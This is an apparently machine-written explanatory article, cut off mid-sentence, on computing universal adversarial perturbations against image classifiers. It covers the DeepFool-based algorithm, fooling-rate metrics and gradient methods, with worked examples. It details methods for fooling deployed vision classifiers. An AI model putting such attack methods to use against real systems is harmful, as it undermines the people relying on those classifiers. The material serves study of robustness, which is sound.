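# Iterative methods for computing universal adversarial perturbations

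## What is a universal adversarial perturbation and how is its success measured?

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a small, fixed pattern of pixel changes that alters an image classifier's output on most of the images it is added to. The altered images are one kind of adversarial example, an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces deliberate attacks on classifiers back to work on spam filters in 2004. The name "adversarial example" dates from around 2014, when researchers found that very small changes to an image can make a deep neural network misclassify it. Those attacks computed a new change for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single change can work on most images and gave an algorithm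 for finding one. Researchers have since computed UAPs in three main ways: by adding up the small steps that carry individual images across a classifier's decision boundary, by gradient ascent on a loss, and by power iteration on the derivatives of one of the network's layers.

### Images, classifiers and two kinds of perturbation

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for every pixel, so it can be represented as a point $x$ in a space of $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ dimensions. The classifier is a function $k$ that assigns each point in this space a label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and $k(x)$ is the class with the highest logit. The surfaces between regions with different labels are called decision boundaries. Perturbing an image means adding a vector with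 $d$ entries to $x$, and the attack succeeds if this moves the point across a decision boundary.

For a single image the natural question is how short that move can be:

$$r(x) = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad k(x+r) \neq k(x).$$

An adversarial perturbation computed for a single image $x$ is specific to that image, so an attacker must solve the problem again for a second image, with full knowledge of the network. A universal perturbation $v$ is the same for every image, so an attacker who has it only needs to add it to the image, without computing gradients or solving an optimisation problem during the attack.

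A universal perturbation has to be larger than one tailored to a single image. Most of the testing in this field uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, note that when the attacker tailors the perturbation to each ImageNet image, a change of 2 units per pixel value is often enough to do an ordinary classifier considerable harm. Earlier work on universal perturbations had allowed 10 units.

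### The definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put two conditions on $v$, one on its size and one on its effect:

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[k(x+v) \neq k(x)\right] \ge \tau.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $\mu$ is the image distribution, and $\tau$ is the share of labels the attacker wants to change, say 0.8. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a changed prediction counts even if the original one was wrong. "Universal" means only that the perturbation works on most images from one distribution. A pattern that works on natural photographs may have no effect on X-rays.

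The definition also doesn't require $v$ to be as small as possible, and more than one $v$ can satisfy it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm five times against the network GoogLeNet, changing only the order of the images, and got five different perturbations. The normalized inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

The definition has barely changed since. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on planting backdoors in networks, restates it and adds that $x+v$ must be a valid image. A pixel value of 250 cannot rise by 10, so very bright or very dark areas of an image receive a little less than $v$.

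Notation varies between papers. From here on, $v$ always means the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ always means the budget. The original paper uses $\xi$ for the budget and $\delta$ for the tolerated failure rate, so its effect condition ends in "$\ge 1-\delta$". Many later papers use $\delta$ for the perturbation itself, and *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) uses $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation. The table also covers *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018), which computes perturbations without any training images, and the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020).

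| Work | Perturbation | Budget | Tolerated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | $v$ | $\xi$ | $\delta$ |
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | $\varepsilon$ | $L$ | none |
| Mopuri and colleagues | $\delta$ | $\xi$ | none |
| Shafahi and colleagues | $\delta$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\xi$ |
| Chaubey and colleagues | $\delta$ | $\xi$ | $\alpha$ |

### Norms and projections

A norm turns a vector into a single number for its size. Two of them matter here:

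$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

A maximum-norm budget of 10 allows every pixel value to change by up to 10. An $L_2$ budget limits the total size of the perturbation, which can be concentrated in one corner of the image. The usual budgets, 10 for the maximum norm and 2,000 for the $L_2$ norm, are not equivalent. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224-by-224 RGB image by 10 has an $L_2$ norm of $10\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3{,}880$, whereas an $L_2$ norm of 2,000 spread evenly changes each value by only about 5.

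Methods that build $v$ step by step keep overshooting the budget and need a way back. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the projection, which is the nearest permitted point. They measure "nearest" in $L_2$ distance whichever norm sets the budget:

$$P_{p,\varepsilon}(v) = \arg\min_{v'} \|v - v'\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|v'\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

With an $L_2$ budget, the permitted set is a ball, and the nearest point to a perturbation $v$ outside it lies on the straight line from $v$ to the centre. Projection therefore rescales $v$ to $v \cdot \min(1, \varepsilon/\|v\|_2)$. With a maximum-norm budget, the set is a cube. The squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel value, and the constraint limits each value separately, so each term can be minimised on its own. Projection therefore clips each value to the range $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.

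The vector $v = (12, -4, 3)$ has an $L_2$ norm of 13. An $L_2$ budget of 6.5 halves it to $(6, -2, 1.5)$. A maximum-norm budget of 10 gives $(10, -4, 3)$, which points in a slightly different direction from $v$.

The term "projection" sometimes refers to rescaling instead. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) uses a maximum-norm budget but replaces $v$ with $\varepsilon v/\|v\|_\infty$ after every step. In the example, this gives $(10, -3.3, 2.5)$, which keeps the direction of the original vector but lies 2.17 from it, while clipping moves the vector by only 2. Rescaling also enlarges any $v$ below the budget until its maximum norm equals $\varepsilon$.

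### The usual ImageNet protocol

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from a crafting set of 10,000 ImageNet training images, on average ten per class. They measured the effect on the 50,000 validation images, which were not used in the computation. Testing on separate images matters because $v$ could fit quirks of the images used to compute it, and the probability in the definition concerns new images.

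They set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the maximum norm or 2,000 in $L_2$. An average validation image has a maximum norm of about 250 and an $L_2$ norm of about 50,000, so either budget is about 4% of a typical image's norm. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) gives the average $L_2$ norm as 50,135. They wanted a pattern that people would hardly notice, and they support that claim with example pictures. Hirano and Takemoto, who allowed 6% and 8%, found their perturbations partly visible on whitish images. Papers that use a pixel scale from 0 to 1 write the maximum-norm budget as 10/255, about 0.039.

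This set-up has lasted. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, used the same 10,000 and 50,000 images and the same budget seven years later. The crafting set is where papers tend to drift:

- Shafahi and colleagues used 5,000 images.
- *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) used 20,000.
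- Hirano and Takemoto crafted on 40,000 of the validation images and tested on the other 10,000.

Two papers that share a budget have therefore not necessarily run the same test.

With 50,000 test images, the sampling error on a true rate of 80% is only about 0.2 percentage points, but results can vary more between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran their preferred version of one attack five times on each of five networks and got standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.5 points, so a one-point lead from a single run is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

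### Fooling rate, accuracy and targeted success

The fooling rate is the share of test images whose label changes when someone adds $v$:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : k(x+v) \neq k(x)\}.$$

Accuracy after attack is the share of images that the model labels correctly once $v$ is added, including any it got wrong before. Targeted success is used when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and is the share of images that receive that label. The three measures can differ a lot. Suppose an attacker wants the model to label every image "sea lion" and tests $v$ on ten images, none of which shows a sea lion.

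| Images | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | "sea lion" |
| 5–6 | right | some other wrong label |
| 7 | right | same, still right |
| 8–9 | wrong | same wrong label |
| 10 | wrong | right |

Seven labels changed (images 1–6 and 10), so the fooling rate is 70%. Accuracy fell from 70% to 20%, since only images 7 and 10 are now classified correctly. Targeted success is 40%.

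In image 10, the perturbation corrected a mistake, but the fooling rate counts this as a success for the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy for this reason, and in 2018 they described the fooling rate as having become uncommon. Mopuri and colleagues argued in the same year that the metric should measure how much the perturbation changes the output, so a poor but very stable classifier should score as stable. The fooling rate has remained common for universal perturbations, and Liu and colleagues called it the most widely used metric in 2023. It also has the practical advantage of not requiring true labels.

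The fooling rate and the drop in accuracy cannot be calculated from each other. Every image that goes from correctly to incorrectly classified changes its predicted label, so the fooling rate is at least as large as the drop in accuracy, but it can be much larger. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the network VGG-16 on validation images from 70.9% to 22.5%, which means the fooling rate was at least 48.4% and could have been as high as 100%.

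Papers also define "fooling rate" differently. Zhang and colleagues describe it in words as the share of misclassified samples, which, read literally, gives 80% in the example. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacking classifiers of radar images, counts only images that the classifier originally got right, which gives 6 out of 7, or 86%. The same perturbation on the same ten images can therefore have a fooling rate of 70%, 80% or 86%, depending on the definition.

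Targeted success is usually the hardest of these to achieve. Zhang and colleagues built a perturbation on VGG-16 that changed 93.6% of the network's labels and caused it to classify 82.9% of images as "sea lion". On GoogLeNet, the same perturbation changed 41.3% of labels, but only 0.02% of images were classified as "sea lion". That is less than the 0.1% that would get this label if a classifier spread its answers evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

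### What random noise achieves

These numbers should be compared with the effect of random noise of the same size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added random vectors of $L_2$ norm 2,000 to the validation images. This changed the predicted label for 10% of images on CaffeNet, a close relative of the 2012 network AlexNet, while their universal perturbation of the same norm changed it for 85%.

Mopuri and colleagues ran the maximum-norm version, drawing every pixel value uniformly between −10 and 10. Across six networks, the fooling rate ranged from 8.4% (VGG-19) to 12.9% (CaffeNet). Such noise has an $L_2$ norm of roughly 2,240 on a 224-by-224 image, so the two controls agree well. The uniform draw is a fairly lenient control, though, because most of its values are well inside the budget, while a crafted perturbation can have many values at the limit. A random pattern of +10s and −10s would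 use the whole budget and make a stricter comparison. Random perturbations succeed much less often in targeted attacks, and Hirano and Takemoto's did so on fewer than 1% of ImageNet images.

Random noise does so badly because the number of dimensions, $d$, is large. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length points towards the nearest decision boundary. To reach a boundary at distance $\|r\|_2$, random noise therefore needs a norm of the order of $\sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_2$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate this norm at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. Dividing by $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$ puts the nearest boundary about 50 units from a typical image, though the formula gives only the order of magnitude.

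A universal perturbation of norm 2,000 is perhaps forty times as long as the shortest perturbation made for one image, and a tenth as long as the random noise needed to fool the classifier equally often. If the decision boundaries around different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as the noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take this tenfold difference as a sign that the boundaries are correlated.

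## How does the original algorithm combine DeepFool steps?

The algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016 builds the universal perturbation $v$ by adding up many small steps, each of which moves one image just across its nearest decision boundary. It computes these steps with the method from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which looks for the shortest change that gives a single image a new label.

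### The step to a flat boundary

Take a classifier with two classes and a linear score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. It gives one label where the score is positive and the other where it is negative, so its decision boundary is the flat surface $f(x) = 0$. A step $r$ from $x$ reaches the boundary when

$$w \cdot (x + r) + b = 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w \cdot r = -f(x).$$

Any $r$ has a part along $w$ and a part perpendicular to $w$. The perpendicular part adds nothing to $w \cdot r$ and only makes $r$ longer, so the shortest step has no such part. Writing $r = \alpha w$ gives $\alpha \|w\|_2^2 = -f(x)$, and therefore

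$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The step is perpendicular to the boundary, and its length is the score divided by the slope. With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -8$ and $x = (2, 3)$, the score $w \cdot x + b$ is 10 and the slope $\|w\|$ is 5, so the boundary is 2 units away. The step is $(-1.2, -1.6)$, which moves the point to $(0.8, 1.4)$, where the score is $2.4 + 5.6 - 8 = 0$.

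With more than two classes there is a boundary between the current class $c$ and every other class $k$, on which the two logits are equal. If the logits are linear, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, then each of these boundaries is again flat, with score $f_k - f_c$ and slope vector $w_k - w_c$. The distance to it is

$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|w_k - w_c\|_2}.$$

DeepFool computes $d_k$ for the other classes, picks the class $l$ with the smallest value and takes the two-class step towards its boundary:

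$$r = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|w_l - w_c\|_2^2}\,(w_l - w_c).$$

The class with the second-highest logit doesn't always have the nearest boundary. Suppose one class's logit trails the current class's by 2 and that gap has a slope of 1, while another class trails by 6 and its gap has a slope of 12. The first boundary is 2 units away and the second only 0.5.

On ImageNet, an exact search for the nearest class boundary would need the gradients of all 1,000 logits at every step, which is slow. Published programs usually compare only the ten classes with the highest logits. This is the default in both *deepfool.py*, a PyTorch script, and CleverHans, a collection of attack code. The shorter list can miss the nearest boundary, making the step longer than necessary.

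### Repeating the step on a curved network

A neural network's logits are not linear in the image, so the formula is only approximate. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current point, using the gradient of each logit there as $w_k$. It takes the resulting step, recomputes the gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. Its output is the sum of the steps.

With two classes, the DeepFool iteration is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. For example, let the score be $f(x) = x^2 - 2$ and start at $x = 2$, where the score is 2 and the slope is 4. The first step leads to $2 - 2/4 = 1.5$, the next to about 1.4167 and the third to about 1.414216. The boundary is at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414214$. Each point is closer to the boundary than the last but still on the original side, so the label never changes.

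Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that DeepFool often converges to a point on the boundary. They therefore multiplied the total perturbation by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$, and the extra length is called the overshoot. In the example, the total step is about −0.586, and lengthening it by 2% moves the point to about 1.4025, which is across the boundary.

Implementations apply the 2% overshoot at different points. In *deepfool.py*, the loop adds it before checking the label and computes the next gradients at the extended point. CleverHans checks the label without the overshoot and scales the total perturbation once at the end. Both programs also add a small constant so that the step isn't zero when the image already lies on a boundary. *deepfool.py* adds 0.0001 to the distance, and CleverHans adds 0.00001 to the logit gap.

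DeepFool moves towards whichever boundary looks nearest at each step, and its inventors acknowledge that it may miss the true minimum. They trust it in practice because it usually needed fewer than three steps and produced slightly smaller perturbations than the slower optimisation method they compared it with. On ImageNet, the average perturbation had an $L_2$ norm of 0.27% of the image's norm for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. For an image of norm 50,000, that is about 135 and 95 units, the same order of magnitude as the 50 units implied by the random-noise estimate. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) later refined the step, arguing that attacks should make more use of the network's geometry.

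### The algorithm line by line

The universal algorithm takes a crafting set of images $x_1, \dots, x_m$, a budget $\varepsilon$ in some norm $p$ and a target fooling rate $\tau$. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image $x_i$. If $k(x_i + v) \neq k(x_i)$, the current $v$ already fools it, so skip to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra step that changes the label: $\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2$ such that $k(x_i + v + r) \neq k(x_i)$.
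4. Add the step and project: $v \leftarrow P_{p,\varepsilon}(v + \Delta v_i)$.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate of $v$ on the crafting set. If it is below $\tau$, return to the first image and keep the current $v$.

For the first image, $v$ is zero, so the step is an ordinary DeepFool perturbation. For later images, DeepFool starts from $x_i + v$ and computes only the additional perturbation needed to change the label. This step is short if $v$ has already moved the image, say, 80% of the way to the decision boundary, and longer if $v$ has moved it away from the boundary.

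Line 3 can use DeepFool unmodified because line 2 compares against the network's own prediction on the clean image. When $v$ fails to fool $x_i$, the network predicts the same label at $x_i + v$ as at $x_i$, so a step that changes the label at $x_i + v$ also makes it differ from the label at $x_i$.

The projection in line 4 is the only step designed to shorten $v$. It can undo earlier progress, because an image that was just across its boundary may fall back when $v$ shrinks. *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kühne and Tödtli, 2020) points out this loss and a related consequence, that the result depends on the order of the images. The algorithm would depend on order even without projection, because each step starts from the $v$ that earlier steps produced.

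Projection probably begins early in the first pass. If every step were about 100 units long, 20 steps in the same direction would use up an $L_2$ budget of 2,000. It would take 400 steps if they were all perpendicular to each other, because the norm then grows with the square root of the number of steps. Both numbers are small compared with a crafting set of 10,000 images, although step lengths surely vary.

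The loop in line 5 may never end, because the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach $\tau$, so practical versions cap the number of passes. Waris Radji's small student reproduction, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022), aimed for 80% on VGG-11 with 1,000 crafting images but reached only 56%.

### A two-dimensional example

Let $v$ have two coordinates, and let the $L_2$ budget be 1.5. There are three images, each with a single flat boundary:

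- $v$ fools image A when $v_1 > 1$.
- $v$ fools image B when $0.6\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2 > 1$.
- $v$ fools image C when $v_2 > 0.9$.

The vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$ all have length 1, so the remaining distance to each boundary is the difference between the two sides of the inequality. Suppose the algorithm takes the images in the order A, B, C and every step goes exactly to the boundary. For now, we count an image on its boundary as done.

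| Image | Missing distance | Step | $v$ after adding | $v$ after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) | (1.24, 0.32) | (1.24, 0.32) |
| C | 0.58 | (0, 0.58) | (1.24, 0.90) | (1.214, 0.881) |

Only the last row needs projection. The vector $(1.24, 0.90)$ has norm $\sqrt{1.5376 + 0.81} \approx 1.532$, so projection multiplies it by $1.5/1.532 \approx 0.979$. The new $v$ fools A and B comfortably, but projection reduces its second coordinate to 0.881, so C keeps its label.

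On the second pass the algorithm skips A and B. For image C, the step again goes straight up, to $(1.214, 0.900)$, which has norm 1.511. Projection pulls it back to $(1.205, 0.893)$. The third pass ends at $(1.202, 0.898)$, and each further pass shrinks the remaining gap to about 36% of its size. The sequence approaches $(1.2, 0.9)$, which lies exactly on both the edge of the budget and C's boundary, but it never crosses that boundary. The algorithm would have stopped after the first pass with a target of 60%, but it would run forever with a target of 100%.

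Yet the vector $(1.1, 1.0)$ fools all three images, and its norm of 1.487 is within the budget. It gives $1.1 > 1$ for A, $0.66 + 0.80 = 1.46 > 1$ for B and $1.0 > 0.9$ for C. To get there from $(1.2, 0.9)$, the first coordinate of $v$ would have to decrease and the second increase. No image's DeepFool step does both. A and B contribute no step once $v$ fools them, and C contributes only a step in its own direction, after which the projection shrinks both coordinates slightly.

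The problem began with the step for B, which used some of the budget to increase the first coordinate when it was already large enough. The algorithm took this step because it processed B before C. Any $v$ that fools A and C also fools B, since $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.32$.

### What the overshoot and the small constant change

A step that ends exactly on the boundary never strictly changes an image's label, so the method needs some overshoot. The 2% overshoot is enough for the first two images in the example, but not for C. The overshoot is 2% of the step, and the step for C shrinks from pass to pass, so the overshoot shrinks with it. Near $(1.2, 0.9)$, an overshoot of $\eta$ turns a gap of $g$ into a gap of about $(0.36 - 0.64\,\eta)\,g$, which is $0.347\,g$ for $\eta = 0.02$. The overshoot would have to exceed 56% for the projected $v$ to cross the boundary.

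The small constant matters more here because it doesn't shrink. The rule in *deepfool.py* adds 0.0001 to the distance and then stretches the total by 2%. With this rule, $v$ moves closer to C's boundary for five passes and crosses it on the sixth, ending about 0.000004 beyond it, still near $(1.2, 0.9)$. So the constant can make a run succeed that would otherwise never end, though the margin is so small that rounding $v$ to whole pixel values could undo it.

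*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely available implementation with some further changes. It visits the images in random order, stops after a set number of passes and accepts any single-image attack in place of DeepFool. It also adds a step to $v$ only if the step changed a label, which discards the output of DeepFool runs that hit their iteration limit. The pseudocode checks the clean image plus the new step, leaving out the current $v$. This may be a notation error, but an implementation should check $x_i + v + \Delta v_i$ instead.

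### Image order

The order of the images can decide whether the algorithm succeeds. These are the results of one pass over the same three images with a 2% overshoot on every step:

| Order | $v$ after one pass | Images that $v$ fools |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1.214, 0.880) | A and B |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | (1.020, 0.918) | all three |
| B, A, C or B, C, A | (1.008, 0.902) | all three |
| C, B, A | (1.001, 1.117) | all three |

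Five of the six orders solve the problem at once, and the remaining one gets stuck. Reshuffling between passes, as Kühne and Tödtli do, would not help. Once $v$ reaches $(1.214, 0.880)$, only image C still contributes a step, so every order gives the same result. Restarting from $v = 0$ in a different order would work.

In a real network, the order of the images also changes which perturbation the algorithm produces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five nearly perpendicular perturbations for GoogLeNet this way, but the five may still be related. They observed that the perturbations share a similar visual pattern. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions also typically have a normalised inner product of about 0.003, so a value near the reported ceiling of 0.1 would be well above chance.

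This variety is consistent with the algorithm's goal, which is to find any $v$ within the budget that reaches the target fooling rate $\tau$. It stops at the first one it finds, without searching for a smaller $v$ or trying to raise the fooling rate further. In the two-dimensional example, the orders that succeed end at norms of 1.35, 1.37 and 1.50, and any of these results is acceptable under its stopping rule. A fooling rate from this method is therefore a lower bound on the highest rate that a perturbation of that size can reach.

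### An L2 step under a maximum-norm budget

Line 3 measures the step in the $L_2$ norm, whichever norm sets the budget. With an $L_2$ budget, the shortest step also uses the least of the budget, at least when $v$ is zero. But under a maximum-norm budget, a step with a larger $L_2$ norm can use less of the budget.

The shortest step in the maximum norm to a flat boundary has a different form, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already worked out in 2015:

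$$r = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|w_l - w_c\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_l - w_c),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $l$ is now the class with the smallest ratio of logit gap to that sum. Every pixel value changes by the same amount, and only the sign varies.

Suppose the slope vector has one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1, and the logit gap is 100. The $L_2$ step is the slope vector multiplied by $100/200$, so it changes the first value by 5 and each of the others by 0.5. The maximum-norm step changes every value by $100/110 \approx 0.91$. Both steps reach the boundary. Under a maximum-norm budget of 3, projection clips the first entry of the $L_2$ step from 5 to 3, and the clipped step reduces the gap by only $10 \times 3 + 100 \times 0.5 = 80$. The maximum-norm step is already within the budget, so projection doesn't change it.

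In the maximum-norm version, the steps tend to concentrate on a few sensitive pixel values, which clipping then cuts. The maximum-norm form of DeepFool would avoid this for a single step, but Nicolae and colleagues note that their toolbox doesn't include it. It is hard to tell from the 2016 results how much this mismatch matters in practice, because the two budgets allow different amounts of change.

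### Results on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm against six ImageNet networks of the time, with their usual crafting set and both of their budgets. They tested each perturbation on the same network they computed it on, so these are white-box results. The table gives the fooling rates on the crafting images and on new images from the validation set. The last column gives the validation rates Kühne and Tödtli measured when they repeated the maximum-norm runs on five of the networks.

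| Network | $L_2$, crafting | $L_2$, new images | Max norm, crafting | Max norm, new images | Max norm, 2020 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% | – |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 59% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 54% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 73% |

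In the original results, the algorithm hardly overfit when it computed perturbations from 10,000 images. The fooling rate was almost as high on new images as on those 10,000. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, for VGG-19 with the $L_2$ budget, and in three cases the rate was slightly higher on new images.

The ranking of the networks depends on the norm. VGG-16 was the easiest of the six to fool with the $L_2$ budget but the second hardest with the maximum-norm budget, where VGG-F and CaffeNet were by far the easiest. A single vulnerability score for each network would not show this difference. The stopping rule also makes the networks harder to compare, since a run that reached its target early could perhaps have achieved a higher fooling rate.

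Kühne and Tödtli's 2020 repeat gave lower fooling rates on four of the five networks, by 4 points on VGG-F and by 24 on VGG-19. They used the published settings where they could find them: a maximum-norm budget of 10, an overshoot of 0.02 and at most ten DeepFool steps per image. They ran 20 passes. By then the average rate typically changed by less than half a percentage point over five passes, so more passes would have done little to close the gap. The original paper did not specify the network weights, so they had to choose pretrained ones. They also lacked the computing power to test all 1,000 class boundaries in each DeepFool step, and found that testing more of them generally raised the fooling rate.

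Another possible cause is that Kühne and Tödtli's pseudocode rescales $v$ to a fixed norm after each step, whereas the original algorithm clips it. With a maximum-norm budget, rescaling shrinks every pixel value whenever a single one exceeds the limit, which leaves most of the budget unused. If their program did the same, it would have produced weaker perturbations for reasons unrelated to the original method. Their results still support the basic claim, since even 54% is far above the 8% to 13% that uniform random noise achieves. They also show that the exact 2016 figures are hard to reproduce from the written description.

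The perturbations also move images to a small set of labels, even though the algorithm doesn't target any particular label. Using GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and in each cluster most of them led to a single label. The researchers suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points. The algorithm may also reinforce the effect, because once $v$ points partly towards one label, the boundary with that label is closer for the next image too, and DeepFool picks the closest boundary.

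### Why not simply add up the per-image perturbations?

A simpler method would compute a DeepFool perturbation for every crafting image, add them all together and rescale the sum to the allowed norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, along with four other alternatives to their algorithm: random noise, the average of the images, and perturbations made for one randomly chosen image by DeepFool and by the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. Their 2017 poster reports that, with all perturbations scaled to the same $L_2$ norm, the universal perturbation had a fooling rate of 85%, while none of the five alternatives exceeded 45%.

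The small example gives the opposite result. The three separate perturbations are $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0.9)$, and their sum is $(1.6, 1.7)$. Rescaled to norm 1.5, the sum is about $(1.03, 1.09)$, which fools all three images, including the one that the algorithm failed to fool in the order A, B, C. Adding the perturbations works well with three images, flat boundaries and no opposing directions.

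A plain sum of DeepFool steps can fail when many images are similar. If nine more images have the same boundary as A, the sum becomes $(10.6, 1.7)$, which rescales to about $(1.48, 0.24)$ and no longer fools C. The original algorithm takes one step for the first of the ten similar images and skips the other nine because $v$ already fools them. If C comes next and then B, it fools all twelve. Because of the skipping rule and the restart from $x_i + v$, each step depends on what $v$ has already achieved, whereas the terms of a plain sum are computed independently. The methods also differ when the network's decision boundaries are curved, because DeepFool computes each term of the sum at the clean image, where the nearest boundary may not be the one that matters once $v$ is 2,000 units long.

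Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) found evidence on why steps from different images don't cancel out. They computed the DeepFool perturbation for many validation images, scaled each to length 1 and used them as the columns of a matrix. Each column is perpendicular to the decision boundary near one image. They then computed the singular values of the matrix, which measure how much of the columns lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These values fell off quickly for CaffeNet, whereas they would fall off slowly for random columns, so the perpendiculars to the boundary near different images lie mostly along a small number of directions.

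To test how far this explains universal perturbations, they drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 of these directions. It changed the label of nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. So 100 directions out of about 150,000 explain much of the effect. The remaining gap to the algorithm's 85% depends on which direction it picks within that space.

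## How do stochastic gradient methods replace the DeepFool steps?

The original algorithm handles one image at a time and runs DeepFool on every image that $v$ fails to fool. Shafahi and colleagues (2018 preprint, 2020 conference paper) objected that this inner loop is slow and that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge. Speed mattered because they also wanted to train networks to resist universal perturbations, which requires updating the perturbation throughout training. They replaced the DeepFool steps with gradient steps on a loss averaged over many images.

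The endless run in the three-image example illustrates the second problem. A convergence proof usually tracks a single quantity that improves from step to step, and the original algorithm has no such quantity.

Shafahi and colleagues reprint the original algorithm with the test for skipping an image reversed, so their version is unsuitable for implementation. It computes a DeepFool step only if $x_i + v$ already has a different label from $x_i$, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute one only if the two labels agree. Followed literally, the reprinted version never changes $v$, because $v$ starts at zero and a zero perturbation fools no image. The error did not affect the experiments, which used the code by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

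### One loss for all the images

The new formulation looks for the $v$ within the budget that makes the network's average loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon} J(v), \qquad J(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i + v,\, y_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the loss that training normally minimises. The network's weights stay fixed, and only $v$ changes. The attack tries to move image $i$ away from the label $y_i$. Liu and colleagues and *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both set $y_i$ to the network's prediction on the clean image, which matches the definition of the fooling rate.

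Each iteration draws a small random batch $B$ from the crafting set and computes the average gradient

$$g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla_v\, \ell(x_i + v,\, y_i).$$

The stochastic gradient method moves $v$ in a direction based on the gradient $g$, then projects the result back into the budget. Because $v$ is added to the image, the gradient with respect to $v$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels of $x_i + v$, which takes one backward pass to compute. A DeepFool step that compares ten classes needs about ten backward passes, and DeepFool may take several steps per image. A graphics processor can also process all the images in a batch at once.

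The batch gradient equals the gradient of $J$ on average over random draws, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, 2016) point out that, in theory, the extra computation for a larger batch roughly cancels this gain, so larger batches help in practice mostly because of parallel hardware. Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe mini-batch training as the common approach to universal perturbations since Shafahi and colleagues' work.

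### Which images contribute most to the gradient

The cross-entropy depends on the image only through the logits $f_k$. The network turns them into probabilities $p_k = e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$, and the loss is

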